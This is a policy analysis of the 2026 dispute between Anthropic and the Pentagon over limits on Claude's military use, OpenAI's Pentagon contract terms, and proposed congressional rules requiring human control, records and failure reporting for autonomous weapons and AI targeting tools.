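Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began.

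In a public statement that day, Amodei wrote that the most advanced current AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and did not object to them on principle. He also said that Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

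Amodei gave no error rate, so outsiders can't check his claim against a test record. The Pentagon had not published evidence that Claude was reliable enough either. The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to put the model in a weapon. Meeting it would require extensive testing, since ruling out a rate of one wrong attack in 1,000 would take about 3,000 engagements without an error.

The Pentagon's main argument was that Congress and the president decide what the military may do, so an unelected supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful operation. This is a reasonable worry about a company whose software is already part of military operations, but a weaker argument against one that states its limits before signing a contract, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

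On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, while the military was using Claude in the war, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the sanctions in two courts. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked a presidential order against the company and a supply-chain designation made under a separate law. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The company was weighing its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on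 Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, but not whether Claude could run a weapon safely or how much human control the law requires.

Anthropic's position is also consistent only if people catch Claude's mistakes. The company considered Claude too unreliable to choose targets by itself, but Claude helped Maven identify points of interest for people to review. Anthropic's prohibition would not have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, because a person almost certainly approved the strike.

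### What OpenAI's promise rules out

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published parts of it at the end of February. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

That promise applies only where those rules require human control, and for most weapons they don't. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials can approve a drone that, when jammed, chooses which tank to attack. Once they do, no department policy requires a person to control that attack, so the promise doesn't apply.

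| Use of the model | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes targets, and a person approves each one | Allowed | Allowed, however fast the approval |
| Picks the tank for a jammed drone that senior officials approved | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Picks the tank for a drone that skipped a compulsory review | Prohibited | Arguable, since policy required a review and not human control |
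| Decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Prohibited | Prohibited, because US policy requires a human in the loop |

OpenAI's clause therefore adds almost no prohibitions to the existing rules on human control of weapons. It does turn a breach of policy into a breach of contract, which gives the company grounds to object. OpenAI also says that the agreement holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed it. That could matter, because President Trump has ordered a revision of the directive. But the version in force at signing was the one from 2023, which lets officials approve the jammed drone.

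A technical limit in the agreement may offer more protection than the clause. OpenAI says it provides its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. A drone that has lost its link therefore couldn't use OpenAI's model to choose a target, whatever the contract allowed. While the link works, though, a model in the cloud could select targets for a whole fleet.

Both companies would struggle to find out how the military uses their models on classified networks. OpenAI says some of its employees with security clearances will stay involved, but they can't tell the public what they see.

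### Seven duties in the Senate bill

Congress can bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself, and it sets much of US defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its version of the act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. Large parts also come from a bill by Mark Kelly, another Democratic senator.

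The framework would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop those parts by rewriting its own policy.

| Duty | Existing policy | What the Senate text would add |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Part of the definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon | A duty for all autonomous weapons, "when appropriate given system design" |
| Means to intervene or terminate | Procedures to switch functions off, and a way to disengage AI systems | A means to stop the use of force "at all stages", with the same qualification |
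| Manual fallback | None | New: manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the system |
| Monitoring data | Feedback on the system's status | Information on the system's "decision logic" |
| Records of target selection | No specific duty | New: records of the data, the logic and the operator's actions |
| Realistic testing against adaptive adversaries | Required | The force of law, and responsibility for the testing office |
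| Repository of failures and near misses | None | New |

Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) imposes its first five duties only "to the maximum extent practicable". It further limits the first three with the phrase "when appropriate given system design", which is close to circular. Engineers who build a missile that nobody can recall can argue that a means of recalling it would not be appropriate given its design. The bill would be stronger if it required them to explain why they did not design one that an operator could abort.

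Manual fallback suits a Patriot, whose crew sits at a console connected to the launchers. It suits a remotely operated drone less well, because jamming cuts the link that manual control needs. The drone's safe fallback is to stop looking for targets or fly home, but the duty doesn't require either.

The text also contains a surprisingly strict requirement that personnel "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, with no exception for weapons that are out of contact. Read literally, this would rule out the jammed drone. The Pentagon would probably reply that the design duties expressly allow for systems that nobody can supervise throughout a mission, so Congress can't have meant to ban them here. If the senators do want a ban, they should say so more clearly.

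The duty to keep records has fewer loopholes and would probably be the most useful. Investigators could use the records to see which data led a weapon to its target, what the operator did and whether the operator had time to do anything else. The public would not see the records, because they would be kept for internal compliance reviews.

### Two levels of "appropriate"

The framework divides weapons into two levels to clarify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail to act as designed, while Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk.

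These are levels of risk, though, and the provision doesn't require a different amount of human judgement for each. Nearly every lethal weapon would be Level 2, including a gun that has three seconds to hit a missile and a drone that circles a village for an hour. The drone's operator could check far more, but the label doesn't indicate how much checking is enough.

The framework also covers "artificial intelligence capabilities", which would include software like Maven that recommends targets for other weapons to hit. This is a large extension, because Directive 3000.09 appears to leave such software out. The framework sorts software into two levels. A capability is Level 2, and gets closer attention, if it uses certain private data, such as health records, or if its failure would severely affect its mission. A targeting tool would probably meet the second test, since its mission is to find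 the right targets. It is still strange that the tests cover medical privacy but don't mention risk to life, including civilian deaths.

### An earlier review by fewer officials

Under the directive, a service can build and fly a prototype before senior officials review the weapon. The Senate text would require the first review earlier, before any decision to start prototyping or formal development. Engineers can add an abort link or a longer delay before launch much more cheaply at that stage.

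Reviewers would also have to verify that the design allows "varying levels of human oversight without requiring redesign". This could help with vetoes, because a commander who found that operators were missing errors in exception mode could switch the weapon to consent mode without waiting for new hardware.

The bill would reduce how many officials must agree, although the Arms Control Association describes its framework as codifying the existing review process. The directive requires three officials to approve development. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would do the review after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for policy would have no required role. The defense secretary could also give the whole job to "a designee", for whom this part of the bill sets no minimum rank.

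The committee makes the testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adversaries who adapt. In the same year, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

Kelly's original bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would give the office a new power to block some autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could not field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision until the office's director certified that it allowed for "ultimate human responsibility". A separate team would first have to attack the system with jamming and false signals. The office would also have 18 months to publish testing standards, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". Such a benchmark could for the first time require testers to measure how often people catch a machine's errors, but the bill lets the office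 decide what to measure.

### A repository that counts successful vetoes

The committee's text would establish a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Under Kelly's bill, which describes how one could work, units would have to report malfunctions, strange behaviour and breakdowns in how people and machines work together. They would also have to report any case in which a system selected a target against its commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

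Those last words would add successful vetoes to the record. Today, when an operator rejects a wrong target, no strike takes place and there may be no investigation. A repository that includes refusals would let analysts study errors that people caught and find out how they caught them.

The repository would not give a reliable success rate for vetoes, because the errors most likely to be missing are those that nobody noticed. Suppose a system wrongly selects 200 targets in a year. Operators stop 120 of the attacks, the other 80 go ahead, and investigators later identify 20 of those as mistakes. The repository would contain 140 errors, and operators would seem to have caught 86 percent of errors when they had caught 60 percent. The repository would therefore need planted errors in exercises as a check.

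Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to model the repository on aviation safety reporting. U.S. pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, so they are more willing to admit mistakes. The bill would also require a way for operators to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal", but the repository would belong to the defense secretary. A lieutenant who nearly shot down a friendly aircraft might doubt that the report would be kept from the people who decide promotions.

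Congress would receive classified briefings on the repository twice a year. The bill does not require any public summary, or even a public count of the reports.

### The House text and the rival bills

An amendment to the House Armed Services Committee's bill would instead make the Pentagon update its policy on AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The policy would cover planning, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. This describes how the US military used AI against Iran better than any definition of an autonomous weapon does. But the Pentagon would write the new policy, so it would have a good deal of freedom over the contents.

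Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is stricter than the committee's text. It covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones when they use AI to recommend or attack targets. It would also restore the rule on lost communications links that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 and extend it from semi-autonomous weapons to autonomous ones, which would prohibit the jammed drone outright.

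The ban would have a military drawback. An enemy who could jam every American drone would know that none of them could attack new targets, while the enemy's own drones might not be restricted in this way.

Schiff's bill would also require the Pentagon to name a commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements" who exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". It defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. In a campaign like the one against Iran, this could mean a four-star admiral answering for 13,000 targets. Responsibility would be clear, but the person best placed to notice an error would be far junior to the admiral.

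Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman to approve AI that supports lethal targeting, in writing, before the military used it in operations. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using each category of system, with a summary of the testing and the names of the people accountable for decisions. In extraordinary circumstances, it could delay the notice until 48 hours after deployment. Congress would get more of a test record than it does now, though a notice about a category of software need not describe how a particular crew performed with it.

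The bills also differ on nuclear weapons. The committee's text prohibits using AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting. The difference matters because a president with a few minutes to decide will depend heavily on the options that other people or software have prepared.

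### The F/A-18 shootdown under the Senate's rules

The April 2003 shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 is a good test case for the framework because the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when the tactical director, reacting to a false track, ordered the launchers to "ready".

Most of the duties would have made little difference. The Patriot already had human supervisors and a way to abort the missile in flight. A manual fallback would have helped only if the crew knew something was wrong, and they seem to have believed the false track was real.

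Clear information on the system's status would probably have helped the director, but the directive already requires that. The bill would add a display of the "decision logic", which might have shown how weak the evidence for the missile was, though a crew expecting an attack could easily have overlooked it.

A requirement to test against clever adversaries would not have addressed the false track, because no enemy had caused it. The broader requirement for realistic conditions could have exposed the fault if testers had placed several batteries near one another, as the Army did in Iraq.

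The certification in Kelly's bill might not have applied. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets "without human supervision", and the Army could have argued that the crew at the console was supervising. The bill also requires new tests after a significant software update or a change in the operating environment, but the fatal decision to keep the launchers on standby would not have triggered them.

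The repository could have recorded problems such as the misclassified tracks in pre-war tests, the loss of the Tornado and the lock-on to an F-16. An analyst with all these reports could have warned every battery that the system's identifications were less reliable than crews believed.

But the Army already knew about the errors in testing and had not fully fixed them. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to analyse reports and share the lessons, but it would not require anyone to correct a fault by a set date or to restrict automatic mode until the fault is fixed.

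### Too slow or too permissive

People who want to field weapons quickly can fairly complain that the framework is too broad, because it would require a review before prototyping for AI capabilities as well as weapons. If the Pentagon started 500 AI projects in a year and all of them needed a review, the under secretary would have to complete two every working day. Reviews done at that rate would themselves become rubber stamps. The seriousness of the problem depends on how many projects the bill exempts and how much of the work the under secretary delegates.

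Reviewing weapons early can also save time. An abort link that engineers leave out of a prototype may take months to add later, and a weapon that attacks friendly aircraft can end up severely restricted, as the Patriot was in 2003. So the case for a review before prototyping is strong for weapons and for software that recommends targets, but much weaker for a program that predicts demand for spare parts.

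Critics on the other side object, correctly, that the framework accepts lethal autonomous weapons. Its opening sentence makes it US policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", while providing "appropriate human oversight". The Pentagon would decide what was practicable and appropriate, and its critics don't trust it to decide either.

Kelly's provision would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the review, or the duty to design for human judgement, by issuing a new directive. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) says the provision would block "the elimination of human involvement in the 'kill chain'", which goes further than the provision's text. A weapon that nobody can contact after launch could still meet the design duties if supervision was not "appropriate"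 for it, and the commander who launched it would count as the human involved.

Opponents of autonomous weapons therefore have to choose between a weak law and a directive that the Pentagon can weaken at any time. The law seems better, mainly because the records and the repository would provide evidence of how often people stop wrong attacks, which a later Congress could use to set a real standard. But Congress might consider the matter settled and never return to it.

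### The bill's status in December 2026

The House committee approved its version 44 to 12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9 the following week, according to MeriTalk. Kelly voted against the Senate bill although he had succeeded in amending it. He objected to its $1.15 trillion total and to the administration's lack of openness with Congress about the war.

The bill then stalled on the Senate floor. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a motion to begin considering it received 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, ten short of the 60 required, and that another motion to take it up was made on 27 July. By mid-September POGO was calling the defence act "almost done", but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

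Both chambers must approve the same text before the president can sign it, and negotiators may drop or rewrite the sections on autonomy. If the act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bills will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce their framework.
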